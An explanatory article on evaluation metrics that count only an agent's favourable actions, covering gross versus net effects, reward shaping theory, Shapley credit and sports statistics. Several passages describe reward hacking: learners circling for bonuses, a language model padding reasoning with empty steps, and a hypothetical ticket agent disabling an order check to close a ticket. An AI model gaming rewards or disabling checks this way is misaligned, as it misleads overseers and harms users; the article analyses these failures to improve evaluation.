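# Evaluation metrics that count only an agent's favourable actions, and what they conceal

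## What does a metric of favourable actions count, and what does it leave out?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a record of what someone or something did into a number. A *positive-only metric* adds up the actions that the evaluator judged favourable and counts every other action as zero, or leaves it out. The term is not an established one, but the practice appears in several fields. A company may report the hours its software assistant saved without subtracting the hours its staff spent repairing the assistant's mistakes. A benchmark may give points for making a program faster and take none away for making it slower. Such totals measure how much good the favourable actions did, but the losses must also be counted to determine whether the overall result was an improvement.

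### Agents, actions and baselines

An *agent* is whatever takes the actions being evaluated. It can be a person, a team or, in much recent work, an AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or calling other software. An *action* is one step the agent takes. Its *value*, *v*, is the change it makes relative to a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without it. If nothing else is changing, the baseline is the state just before the action, and *v* is the state after minus the state before.

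In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) calculated such values for the commands of AI agents repairing a small emulated network of six computers joined through one router. They measured the repair distance, which is the smallest number of commands needed to restore every connection. A command that fixes a broken element shortens this distance by one, and a command that breaks a working element lengthens it. (They also deduct one point for every turn used, which is left out here.) About half of the agents' commands only inspected the network, leaving the distance unchanged. The same command can be a repair in one state of the network and useless or harmful in another, so its value can't be determined from its text alone.

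The evaluator has to choose the baseline, and the choice can decide whether a value comes out positive. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI coding agents try to speed up 32 scientific programs, and its baseline is the running time of the program as supplied. When Liu, Li and colleagues recalculated the results with every baseline time raised by 1%, 50 correct submissions that had earned nothing earned something. *MACIE* (2025), a method for dividing the result of joint behaviour among several agents, uses a different baseline. It replaces one agent with random behaviour and compares the outcomes, so a negative value means that acting at random would have gone better.

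### Gross gain, gross loss and net effect

Once every action has a value, three totals follow:

- gross gain: *P* = the sum of max(*v*, 0)
- gross loss: *N* = the sum of max(−*v*, 0)
- net effect: *P* − *N*

The value of max(*v*, 0) is *v* when *v* is positive and zero otherwise, while max(−*v*, 0) gives the size of *v* when *v* is negative and zero otherwise. *P* therefore adds up all the improvements and *N* all the damage, and *P* − *N* equals the sum of all the values.

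A positive-only metric reports *P*. The net effect cannot exceed *P*, but it could be any amount lower, because *N* could be anything. American job figures show how little this upper limit may reveal. *Business Employment Dynamics* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports gross job gains, gross job losses and the net change for private employers. Workplaces that grew or opened added 7,577,000 jobs in the quarter to March 2025 and 7,598,000 in the quarter to June. Anyone following gross gains alone would have seen a steady labour market. But gross losses rose from 7,315,000 to 7,893,000, so the net change went from a gain of 262,000 jobs to a loss of 295,000.

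Counting only favourable actions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each take four actions on a project, and the evaluator records progress at the start and after every action.

| Agent | Progress | Values of the actions | Gross gain | Gross loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 30, 50, 20, 40 | +30, +20, −30, +20 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | +15, +15, +15, +15 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

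A has the higher gross gain, 70 points to B's 60, but B's project is 20 points further along. A's last action recovered 20 of the 30 points that its previous action had destroyed, and gross gain counts those 20 points as new progress.

When each action is measured against the state just before it, the intermediate states cancel out of the net effect, which depends only on where the project started and finished. Gross gain also depends on the changes along the way. An agent could repeatedly undo ten points of progress and then restore them, adding ten to *P* each time without any net progress, so a reward for progress can produce loops.

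Gross gain also depends on what the evaluator treats as one action. If A's four actions are grouped into two, with values of +50 and −10, *P* drops from 70 to 50 and B takes the lead on the positive-only metric as well, even though the project hasn't changed. The job statistics show the same effect. When one shop in a chain hires ten people and another lets ten go, a count by workplace shows ten gains and ten losses, while a count by firm shows neither. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that its gross totals are lower by firm for this reason, but that the net change, before seasonal adjustment, is identical. This makes gross gain hard to compare across AI agents, since one developer may log every command and another only the finished task.

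Paying people or programs by gross gain also favours gambles. A project with even chances of doing 100 units of good or 300 units of harm has an expected net effect of −100, but its expected gross gain is +50, which beats a project that reliably does 40 units of good. The forum post *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* raises this objection to markets in which funders pay for good works after seeing the results. In such a market, backers of a risky project would profit if it turned out well but owe nothing if it did damage.

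### Where a loss can disappear

In practice, some losses never get their own entry in the record, although we have assumed so far that they all do. A loss can be left out at three places.

Harm can go uncounted when it is part of an action whose benefit is larger. Liu and colleagues timed many of the submitted programs on several inputs each. Of 342 correct programs that were faster in total, 102 were slower than the original on at least one input, and 28 were slower by more than 5% on at least one. Some of these slowdowns are probably timing noise, and none of the 107 programs that at least doubled the overall speed was slower on any input. The total is still right for a user who runs the same mix of inputs, but someone who runs only the slow input has a worse program than before, and the overall speedup doesn't show this. Keeping the sign of each action's value would not reveal the slowdown,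 because the overall value is positive, so the evaluator has to look at the results for each input.

One way to do that is to add a guard, a second measurement that must not get worse. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that pushes changes to a live system. A change counts as a safe improvement only if it raises a goal measure, such as user engagement, by at least 10% and does not worsen a guard measure, such as system crashes. A change that meets the goal but also does harm is therefore not counted, provided the harm shows up in the guard measure. But the agent's quality in this example is the number of safe improvements, so a change that brings the system down adds zero, the same as a change with no effect.

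A metric can also hide losses by leaving harmful actions out of the count or recording them as zero. Statisticians call the first practice truncation and the second censoring. The reward in *Accelerate Bench* is censored in this way. A correct program earns the fraction of running time it saves, so doubling the speed earns 0.5, but a slower program earns 0 however slow it is. In an earlier version of the benchmark, 98 of 384 runs earned nothing, 59 because the program failed the correctness checks and 39 because it was correct but no faster. Liu and colleagues point out that the size of the slowdowns cannot be recovered from the rewards.

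Scoring a slower program as zero is defensible if the user can time it and keep the old one, because the user then loses only the effort of trying it. An agent that deletes files or sends messages on a live system may not give the user that chance to refuse, so the same defence may not apply.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, includes slowdowns in its speed score, entering each as a number below 1 if a statistical test confirms it. Suppose an agent makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5, the square root of their product, is 1, which means no improvement on balance. *Accelerate Bench* also reports a geometric mean, but enters the slower program as 1, so the result is about 1.41. *HPCAgent-Bench* still leaves programs with wrong output out of the speed score, though it reports the success rate next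 to it.

A loss can also be measured but then obscured in the write-up. In one of the simulated tasks in *MACIE*, a chase between predators and prey, one agent has a value of −8.3 and the other +3.3. The table also lists percentage contributions, which match the relative sizes of these values with their signs removed, so the harmful agent is listed with 71.4% of the contribution.

Including the negative values corrects all of these omissions, but it doesn't help when an action scores well locally and worsens the overall outcome. A *local score* is the value an evaluator gives an action based on its immediate or nearby effects. The *overall outcome* is the final result that the evaluation is meant to judge. If agent A's evaluator looked only at the part of the project that the third action affected and saw an improvement there, they might record +10 instead of −30. The values would then be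 +30, +20, +10 and +20, for a gross gain of 80, a gross loss of zero and a net effect of 80, although the project stands at 40. No negative value has been left out, so only a separate measurement of the finished project would reveal the error.

Labarta and colleagues avoid this problem by defining each value as a change in the distance to a fully repaired network, so the values in an episode must add up to the change from the first state to the last. Few tasks have a distance that is so easy to measure. Their network has no alternative routes and each fault takes exactly one command to fix, so the distance is just the number of broken elements.

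Even if each action is measured perfectly, the values may not add up, because actions interact. In one program from *Accelerate Bench*, a code change made the program 1.01 times as fast on its own and 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place, so its value depends on whether the other change has been made. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for teams of agents. Fixed values for each agent can add up to the value of every possible group only if the agents do not interact. The same is true of a set of actions. Interactions can also cause losses that no single action accounts for, as when two edits that are each harmless alone break a program together.

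### Why evaluators use such metrics anyway

The simplest reason to count only successes is that they are easier to see, log and attribute than failures. A finished task leaves a record with a time and a name on it. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* describes a unit that counts each discrete task an agent completes, such as processing a prompt or calling a tool. Software can count these tasks without anyone judging the results. Microsoft's *How we measure the value of AI at work* credits its Copilot assistant with six minutes saved for each search. That figure has a baseline, since it comes from comparing users with non-users, but it is an average, so a search that sends an employee to the wrong file still adds six minutes.

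*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025. Technical measures such as task success and speed appeared in 83% of the papers, and measures of safety or governance in 53%. The reviewers see a preference for measures that are automatable, repeatable and suited to leaderboards. Technical measures do not necessarily count only favourable actions, and the review did not count how many did.

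Evaluators usually have to look for harm, which takes more work than counting favourable actions. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) wrote 460 tests for beneficial behaviour in chatbots and 349 for harmful behaviour, and had simulated users press the chatbots towards failure over several turns. Ten models showed the beneficial behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The tests cover different behaviours, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give a net effect. But an evaluator who ran only the tests for beneficial behaviour would have done much less work and reported only the higher figure.

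Harm often appears only after the evaluation has ended. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, observed that short-term quantities such as clicks and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than long-term trends, which have many causes. Only 5% of the papers reviewed by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues tracked anything over time. In software the delay can be long. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found a 25% rise in code complexity in open-source projects using the AI coding tool Cursor, and developers have to deal with that complexity whenever they next need to understand the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) set out to trace whether flaws introduced by AI assistants stay in real projects, because researchers still knew little about this.

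An action may also create work for someone the metric doesn't cover. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) describes how quick gains in writing code can lead to lasting maintenance work for a project's experienced developers, who review the extra code and fix what is wrong with it. If the evaluator records only the hours of the programmer who used the assistant, the total omits the time these developers spend.

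## How can steps that each look helpful make the result worse?

An agent's count of favourable actions can keep rising while the project gets worse. This can happen in the loop already mentioned, in which the agent undoes its own progress and earns credit for restoring it.

### Credit for going in circles

The standard example of a loop comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, who used reinforcement learning to teach a program to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts to the actions that earn more. A program rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to reach it by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. They call this *shaping*, a term from experimental psychology, where B. F. Skinner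 got a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the side of each circle where it approached the goal and lost none when it moved away on the other side.

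Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates this problem with four positions in a row and a goal just beyond the last one. Every move subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. To get the learner to the goal sooner, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right. The bonus can also be based on a *potential*, a number for how promising each position is. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move to the right raises the potential by 3 and a move to the left lowers it by 3. A lap runs from the first position to the fourth and back.

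| Shaping reward | Three moves right | Three moves left | Shaping total | Cost of six moves | Total per lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | +9 | 0 | 9 | −6 | +3 |
| Signed | +9 | −9 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Under positive-only reward, each lap earns 9, or 3 after subtracting 6 for the moves. Riding straight to the goal from the first position earns 106, and a learner that keeps lapping passes that total after 36 laps. If there is no time limit and late rewards count as much as early ones, the learner earns the most by lapping forever and never reaching the goal. With signed reward, a lap earns 0, so its six moves leave a net loss of 6.

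Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle's problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The learner started in one corner, the goal was in the opposite one, and every move to the right or down earned a bonus. Its performance got worse with training because it learned to go round in circles collecting bonuses. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the same kind of bonus did less damage, probably because the aim there is to keep going for as long as possible, so collecting bonuses indefinitely doesn't conflict with it.

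Rewards for steps of reasoning can produce the same behaviour in language models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems. They rewarded it for right answers and also for each step of its reasoning, which a second model scored between 0 and 1. A pointless step scored low but still above zero, so writing more steps always increased the total reward. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the model padded its solution with steps that contained little more than a word such as "ready" or "nothing", and collected a total of 146.42. Its accuracy on MATH, a collection of difficult problems, fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training with a reward for right answers alone raised accuracy to 30.6%.

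Gao and colleagues then replaced each score with the difference between neighbouring scores, so the total no longer grew with the number of steps. Accuracy was 30.7%, hardly better than when only right answers were rewarded, which suggests that the change mainly prevented damage. Adding a cap on high scores raised accuracy to 31.4%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that writes critiques. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of a human critic's points that it matched. Superfluous critiques carried no penalty, so the model wrote far too many, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises superfluous critiques, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Such a penalty doesn't prevent repetition if the evaluator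 fails to recognise it, and the researchers had to instruct the judging model to look for repetition first.

### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe to add. Let Φ(*s*) be the potential of state *s*, and suppose an action takes the agent from *s* to *s*′. The shaping reward for that action is

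*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If γ is 1, there is no discounting and *F* is just the change in potential, as in the signed row of the table.

Now add up the shaping rewards for three moves through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, discounting the later ones:

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

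The terms γΦ(*s*₁) and γ²Φ(*s*₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, making this a telescoping sum. However many moves there are, only the discounted final potential minus the starting potential remains. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, therefore loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

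Under the theorem, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, because shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's total. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

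*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even an inaccurate potential leaves the ranking unchanged, though it may slow learning. This is useful when the potential comes from a language model's guesses. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that designers who use feedback from a language model should either adopt this form or justify doing something else.

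The condition on the final potential matters when runs can end in different places. Without it, a learner that runs out of time with the bicycle in the fourth position keeps 9 points of shaping reward, so it might settle for getting near the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero wherever a run ends, even if it ends only because of a time limit.

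Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, deliberately break this condition. They train AI agents on long computing tasks that the agents seldom finish, using a method that learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If the chance of success is 5%, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the agent would learn nothing from those groups if only success were rewarded. They therefore use a potential between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the task the agent has completed and falls when the agent destroys finished work. Each attempt earns a quarter of its final potential, plus 1 if it passes. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and any other at most 0.25. The agent is thus rewarded for partial progress, but gains nothing extra by undoing work and doing it again.

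With discounting, the sign of a shaping reward doesn't reliably show whether an action helped. If γ is 0.99, an action that improves the potential from 100 to 101 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Müller and Kudenko show that when potentials are positive, every sufficiently small improvement receives a negative shaping reward. An evaluator who wants to know which actions helped should look at the undiscounted changes in potential.

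Some designers stop agents from gaining reward through loops without subtracting credit for lost progress. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a failed attempt credit only for getting further than it had before. Without that rule, success fell by 3.6 points, to 90.1%. The rule prevents an agent from getting credit again for regaining lost progress, but an agent that permanently loses its progress still keeps the credit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus the agent can earn only once may change which route it prefers.

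*ViStep-RL* (2026) uses signed progress instead, so an agent that loses a verified result and then regains it gets no net reward for the cycle and is still penalised for any errors on the way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 from the score of a solution that goes in circles, but sets the minimum total at zero. A solution that already has no credit therefore receives no penalty for looping.

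### Scores that stop too soon

Telescoping ensures that the total matches the change in whatever the potential measures, but the potential may measure too little. Suppose an AI agent works through a company's tickets, which are requests and fault reports from users. In one ticket, a user complains that the order form keeps rejecting orders. The agent finds the automated check that rejects them, disables it and closes the ticket, and the evaluator records +1. Without the check, the company sends parcels to incomplete addresses over the next few weeks, and having to correct this counts as −5 on the same scale.

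The net effect is −4, but the record contains only the +1. Signed scoring gives the same result as positive-only scoring here, because the evaluator stopped looking before there was any harm to subtract. If the agent closes ten tickets and disables a check on three of them, the record shows +10, while the net effect is 10 − 15 = −5. Disabling a check on one ticket in five cancels the whole benefit.

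The shaping theorem can't correct this either. A potential that counts closed tickets still telescopes, and its total is the number of tickets the agent closed. The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the ranking under the original reward. If that reward also counts closed tickets, an agent that disables checks will rank highly with or without shaping.

Evaluating the agent a month later would record the damage, but the evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give delayed damage. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 5 that arrives 161 steps later counts for less than 1, so disabling the check would score as a net gain even with the damage recorded. Coding agents that break existing tests during long runs, which a later section covers, can cause delayed damage of this kind.

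Hu and colleagues reduce the problem by building each task backwards from a complete correct answer, so they can compare the agent's files with the right ones after every turn. The score for each stage of the work can't exceed the lowest score among the earlier stages it depends on, so a tidy summary of badly cleaned data gets a low score. Before accepting a task, they run 14 attempts to cheat on it and require every one to score zero. A company's ticket list has no such answer key, so its evaluator would have to check separately for problems the agent's actions cause later.

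A score can also cover too few agents. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* gives an example in which two agents answer the same question and a router, a program that picks which answer to use, chooses agent 1's answer 80% of the time. A common training rule gives the reward for a right answer only to the chosen agent. The table compares agent 1's average reward with its contribution, which is how much its presence changes the expected result.

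| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.8 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| wrong | right | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are right, agent 1 receives a reward of 0.8, although agent 2 would have done just as well alone. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 lowers the chance of a right answer from 100% to 20%, but its reward is zero. In both cases the reward is too high by 0.8, which is the amount agent 2 loses by having agent 1 as a competitor. The paper also calculates the effect of training with this rule in eight small systems, and all eight ended up worse than when every agent received the system's result as its reward.

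### Losses on the way to a gain

Judging actions over a short period can also make a good action look bad. To move a program to a new database, an agent may have to remove the old one first, which temporarily breaks much of the program. Suppose its progress rises from 0 to 40, falls to 10 when it removes the old database, and then rises to 80. The values of its actions are +40, −30 and +70, for a gross gain of 110, a gross loss of 30 and a net effect of 80.

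Gross loss can therefore include steps that were not mistakes. If a project at 40 can reach 80 only by first dropping to 10, an agent that refuses every action with a negative value will leave it at 40. An evaluator who checks the project at 10 may also conclude, wrongly, that the agent should have stopped earlier. The signed total is right as long as the evaluator waits until the end. Hu and colleagues' reward works this way, so two submitted attempts that finish with identical files earn the same reward, whatever happened along the way.

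That corrects the score for the whole run, but the second action is still marked −30. To judge the action itself, the evaluator needs a potential that accounts for future reward. Ng and colleagues suggested the *optimal value function*, written *V*\*, which is the total reward an agent can still expect from a state if it acts as well as possible from then on. Müller and Kudenko explain that with this potential, the shaped reward (the original reward plus *F*) is exactly zero for an optimal action and less than zero for any other. Removing the old database would score zero, because it is part of the best available route.

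The same calculation also gives disabling the check a negative shaped reward. If there is no discounting and a proper repair of the order form would close the ticket with no later penalty, *V*\* is 1 before the agent acts. The proper repair earns 1 and leaves *V*\* at 0, so its shaped reward is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Disabling the check also earns 1 but leaves *V*\* at −5, because the penalty is still to come, so its shaped reward is 1 − 5 − 1 = −5.

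An evaluator who could calculate *V*\* would already know how to do the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the learner's current estimate of *V*\* and updates the potential as the estimate improves, which sped up training on a set of Atari video games. An estimate can still miss harm that comes much later, just as a count of closed tickets does. Basketball players need a similar rough estimate when they decide whether to shoot or wait for a better chance, and the next section describes that choice with a model of shot selection.

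### Changes that spoil each other

Suppose two agents try to speed up a website. Agent A keeps recently viewed pages in the server's memory, and agent B does the same with search results. Either change alone would improve the site by 3 points, but together they use up the memory and slow the server down, leaving the site 2 points worse than it was at the start.

Testing each change alone and adding the results gives 3 + 3 = 6, but the two changes together give −2. Both tests are accurate, but the sum is 8 too high because neither test included the other change. If *v* is the value of a set of changes, the interaction is *v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) = −2 − 3 − 3 = −8.

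An evaluator could instead give each agent its *marginal credit*, the amount by which the total changes when its work is added to what is already there. If A goes first, it gets +3, and B gets −2 − 3 = −5. If B goes first, the credits are swapped. They add up to −2 in either order, but the agent that goes second gets the negative credit. A metric that counts only positive credits would give a score of +3, even though the website has become slower.

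The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, removes the dependence on order by averaging each agent's marginal credit over all orders. Here there are two orders, so each agent gets (3 − 5)/2 = −1.

| How the evaluator gives credit | Agent A | Agent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each change alone | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| Marginal credit, A first | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Marginal credit, B first | −5 | +3 | −2 |
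| Shapley value | −1 | −1 | −2 |

*MACIE* uses Shapley values to divide credit among agents and lists the advantages of doing so. The credits add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and an agent that never changes any result gets zero. If the agents take part in two separate tasks, each agent's credit for both together is the sum of its credits for each. Shapley values are hard to compute in practice because the number of combinations doubles with every additional agent or change. Twenty changes have more than a million combinations, so *MACIE* estimates the values from a random sample.

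A fair division of the result doesn't tell developers what to do next. Developers who removed both changes because each has a Shapley value of −1 would bring the website back to 0, whereas removing only one would leave it at +3. To find this out, they have to compare the results of the different combinations.

No other set of fixed scores would avoid the problem. As mentioned earlier, *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* shows that fixed scores can add up to the value of every group only if adding an agent always changes the value by the same amount, whoever else is present. Here A and B are each worth +3 alone, so each would need a score of +3. The pair would then have to be worth 6, but it is worth −2. The Shapley values add up correctly for the pair but not for A alone, which has a value of +3 and a credit of −1.

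In the paper's own example, interaction produces a gain instead of a loss, because two agents that achieve nothing separately are worth 1 together. Each would score zero alone, so solo scores can conceal gains from interaction as well as losses.

Alternatively, an agent's credit can depend on which others are already there. The paper proves that if the credits must add up to the group's value whatever order the agents are added in, each agent's credit must be its marginal credit, the value it adds to those already there. The evaluator still has to decide what the system would look like without the agent. The paper's options are to delete the agent or to keep it in place and average over the outputs it might have produced. Deletion doesn't suit systems that stop working when one part is missing.

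The evaluator doesn't need any of this to judge the website, which is at −2 however the blame is divided. Rewarding every agent with the system's total also trains them in the right direction, but each agent's reward then depends on the luck of all the others. The paper tested the alternative, rewarding each agent for an estimate of its own contribution, by training teams of nine language-model agents on school mathematics problems. Copies of an agent trained this way beat copies trained on the shared result in 24 of 30 comparisons. The paper found no clear difference in teams of three, where other agents' luck affects the shared result less.

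## What has sport learned from counting only good plays?

Sports analysts can check their measures more easily than most evaluators because every match ends with an undisputed score. Even so, traditional sports statistics mostly count favourable actions, such as goals, points and stolen bases. Analysts have since worked out how much many of these actions help a team and how much the failed attempts hurt it, and some famous totals now look much less impressive.

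### Stolen bases and the cost of getting caught

In baseball, a player who reaches first base must get round second and third base and back to home plate to score a run. He usually advances when a teammate hits the ball, but he may also run for the next base while the pitcher is throwing. If he arrives safely, he has stolen a base. If a fielder touches him with the ball first, he is out, and his team loses both the runner and one of the three outs it gets before the other side bats.

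Analysts put the two results on one scale by using *run expectancy*, the average number of runs a team scores from a given situation until its turn at bat ends. There are 24 situations, because each of the three bases can be occupied or empty and there can be zero, one or two outs. Run expectancy works like the potentials in the previous section, so a play's value is the change in run expectancy it produces. Epstein (2025), in *Lead Distance Optimization*, gives an example using a table from the statistics site FanGraphs. With a runner on first base and no outs, a team can expect 0.831 runs. If the runner steals second, this rises to 1.068, a gain of 0.237. If the fielders catch him, it falls to 0.243, a loss of 0.588.

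Let *g* be the gain from a stolen base, *c* the cost of being caught and *p* the runner's chance of success. An attempt breaks even when

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* = 0, which gives *p* = *c*/(*g* + *c*)

In Epstein's example, the break-even success rate for stealing a base is 0.588/(0.237 + 0.588), or 71.3%. By the same table, the rate for a runner on first is 71.8% with one out and 70.2% with two. Counting only stolen bases sets *c*, the loss from being caught, to zero, so the break-even rate is also zero and every attempt seems worth making.

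Rickey Henderson of the Oakland Athletics stole 130 bases in 1982, the most in any season since 1900. Major League Baseball's tribute, *Will anyone ever threaten this Rickey record?* (2022), also reports that opponents caught him 42 times, and that only seven other players stole more than 42 bases that year. He succeeded in 75.6% of his 172 attempts, a little above the break-even rate. The table values his season in three ways. The first row comes from the blog Field of Cards (2009), which published only totals, so the values per attempt were calculated by division. The second uses the league's figures from Baseball Savant's *pitcher running game*, and the third applies Epstein's example to every attempt.

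| Run values | Stolen base | Time caught | Break-even rate | Gross gain | Gross loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of Cards | +0.17 | −0.49 | 74.2% | 22.2 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| Baseball Savant | +0.20 | −0.45 | 69.2% | 26.0 | 18.9 | 7.1 |
| Epstein's example | +0.237 | −0.588 | 71.3% | 30.8 | 24.7 | 6.1 |

The net effect is between 7% and 27% of the gross gain. Using the values in the first row, it would have been negative if Henderson had been caught four more times. All the rows are approximate, because Baseball Savant's values are averages from a page about present-day pitchers and Henderson did not always run from first base with no outs. According to a Baseball Prospectus article, analysts later revised the figure of 1.6 runs to 5.3.

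The same article shows that the result also depends on which losses the analyst counts as part of stealing. In ten of the 42 cases, the pitcher threw Henderson out at first base before he had a real opportunity to run. Without those ten outs, the net effect would be 11.6 runs instead of 7.1, using Baseball Savant's values. But a runner who plans to steal stands further from the base, which makes him easier to throw out, and that is a good reason to count them. Besides stealing, Henderson gained 22 extra bases on his teammates' hits. With such advances included, Baseball Prospectus ranks his 1982 season as the third most valuable on record for baserunning.

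Baseball analysts now routinely count both successful and failed attempts to steal bases. Baseball Reference's *Position Player WAR Calculations and Details* includes runs from stolen bases and from times caught in each player's total, and FanGraphs publishes a similar figure. In *A First Look At Statcast's Stolen Base Leaderboards*, FanGraphs calls a season in which Lane Thomas succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts anachronistic. By Baseball Savant's values, his attempts lost his team about one run, although 26 stolen bases looks like a contribution. Teams also seem to have changed their behaviour. According to FanGraphs' *RE+*, they assume that a runner must steal about two bases to make up for each time he is caught, and the number of players with 30 stolen bases in a season fell from 25 in the 1980s to 13 in the 2010s.

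### Passes that lose the ball

A baseball runner either reaches the base or doesn't, but most actions in football (soccer) have no such clear result. Teams pass the ball for long periods and seldom score. Shots and assists, the passes that set up goals, make up less than 1% of all actions with the ball, according to *Valuing On-the-Ball Actions in Soccer* (Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares two methods of valuing the rest.

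*Expected threat*, or xT, which Karun Singh introduced in 2018, divides the pitch into zones and estimates the chance that a team with the ball in each zone will go on to score:

xT(*z*) = *s*(*z*) · xG(*z*) + *m*(*z*) · Σ *T*(*z*→*z*′) · xT(*z*′)

Here *s*(*z*) is the chance that a player in zone *z* shoots, and xG(*z*) is the chance that a shot from there scores. *m*(*z*) is the chance that the player moves the ball instead, and *T*(*z*→*z*′) is the chance that the move takes it to zone *z*′. The sum runs over all zones *z*′. Since each zone's value depends on the others, the analyst starts with every value at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. With 192 zones, this took six rounds. A pass or dribble from *z* to *z*′ is then worth xT(*z*′) − xT(*z*).

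Soccerment's *Expected Threat* notes that passes and dribbles away from the goal can lower xT, and Van Roy and colleagues keep the negative values when they add up a player's actions, so xT is not strictly a positive-only metric. But it values only successful moves. socceraction's *Expected Threat (xT)*, the documentation for the software package that implements both methods, tells users to apply xT only to moves that keep the team in possession, and its sample code removes failed moves first. A safe pass backwards may therefore lower a player's total a little, while a pass straight to an opponent leaves it unchanged. Lost balls do lower the values of the zones where they are common, because the model lets a possession end without a goal, but they are not deducted from the total of the player who lost the ball.

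Suppose a player tries ten difficult passes from a zone worth 0.02 to one worth 0.10, and completes three. His xT total is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24. Each failed pass loses the 0.02 his team already had. If it also gives the opponents a chance worth 0.02, the seven failures subtract 0.28, and his net effect is −0.04. The break-even formula from baseball gives the same result. With *g* = 0.08 and *c* = 0.04, he needs to complete a third of these passes to break even, and he completed 30%.

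The second method, VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities), includes the risk. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, trained one model to estimate the chance that the team with the ball will score within the next ten actions, and another to estimate the chance that it will concede. An action's value is

*V* = Δ*P*(score) − Δ*P*(concede)

where Δ is the change the action causes. A value of +0.05 means the action is expected to contribute 0.05 goals to the player's team, and −0.05 means the same for the opponents. The models use the last three actions, the time and the score as well as the ball's location.

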